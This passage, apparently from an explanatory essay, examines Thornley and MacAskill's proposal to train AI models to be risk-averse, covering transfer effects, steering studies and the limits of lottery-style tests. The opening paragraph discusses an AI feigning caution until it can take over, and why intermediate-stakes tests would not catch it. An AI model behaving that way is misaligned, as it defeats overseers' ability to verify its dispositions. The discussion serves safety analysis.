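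Another worry is that an AI with large ambitions could pretend to be risk averse until it had a real chance to take over. Thornley and MacAskill accept that such an AI would be dangerous and that risk-aversion training might not prevent it. They argue that the training makes this outcome less likely because its target is broad. Even an AI that wants paperclips can be safe to deal with if it is cautious about getting the resources to make them. This gives some reason to hope that training will work, but tests at intermediate stakes can't confirm afterwards that it did, because an AI that was pretending would also pass them.

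A sophisticated AI might also reason its way out of its caution, because preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe looks foolish. Thornley and MacAskill reply that these preferences are coherent, so nobody can exploit the AI through a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Repetition doesn't undermine the preferences either, because an agent with this curve that rejects each of several independent gambles also rejects the whole set. This gives the AI one less reason to abandon risk aversion, but it doesn't show that training will instil the preference firmly.

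The proposal also depends on some kinds of transfer not happening. An AI that is cautious with its own resources should still invest a user's money as the user wishes. Dhoot and colleagues found that after character training, all four models more often preferred smaller rewards sooner to larger rewards later, which is another unwanted change.

### Traits that training creates

When training on small gambles changes a model's choices about GPU hours, this shows that training can connect the two kinds of choice, but not that they were connected before. Similarly, pupils taught to calculate expected values might then make more similar choices in lotteries and insurance problems, even if no single attitude had governed both before the lessons.

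Steering comes closer to testing a model's existing dispositions, because it doesn't change the model's weights. In the four small models, it gave little evidence of a disposition shared between even two games. Results might differ in larger models, but outside researchers usually can't steer the strongest closed models.

Training could give a model's lottery score and its investment advice a common cause, but that doesn't show that they had one before training. A bank that buys an existing model therefore can't assume they do. This may not matter to a company that plans to train a model to be risk-averse.

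An ordinary lottery score can also miss the kind of caution that Thornley and MacAskill want. An AI with the smaller coefficient, 0.000001 per dollar, would value an even chance of $2,001 or nothing at about $1,000, so it would appear risk neutral in a test with small prizes. Its caution would show only at much higher stakes, such as Mikaelson and colleagues' gamble between $5 million and $15 million. There it would give up 43% of the expected value, while the most cautious model they tested gave up 24%.
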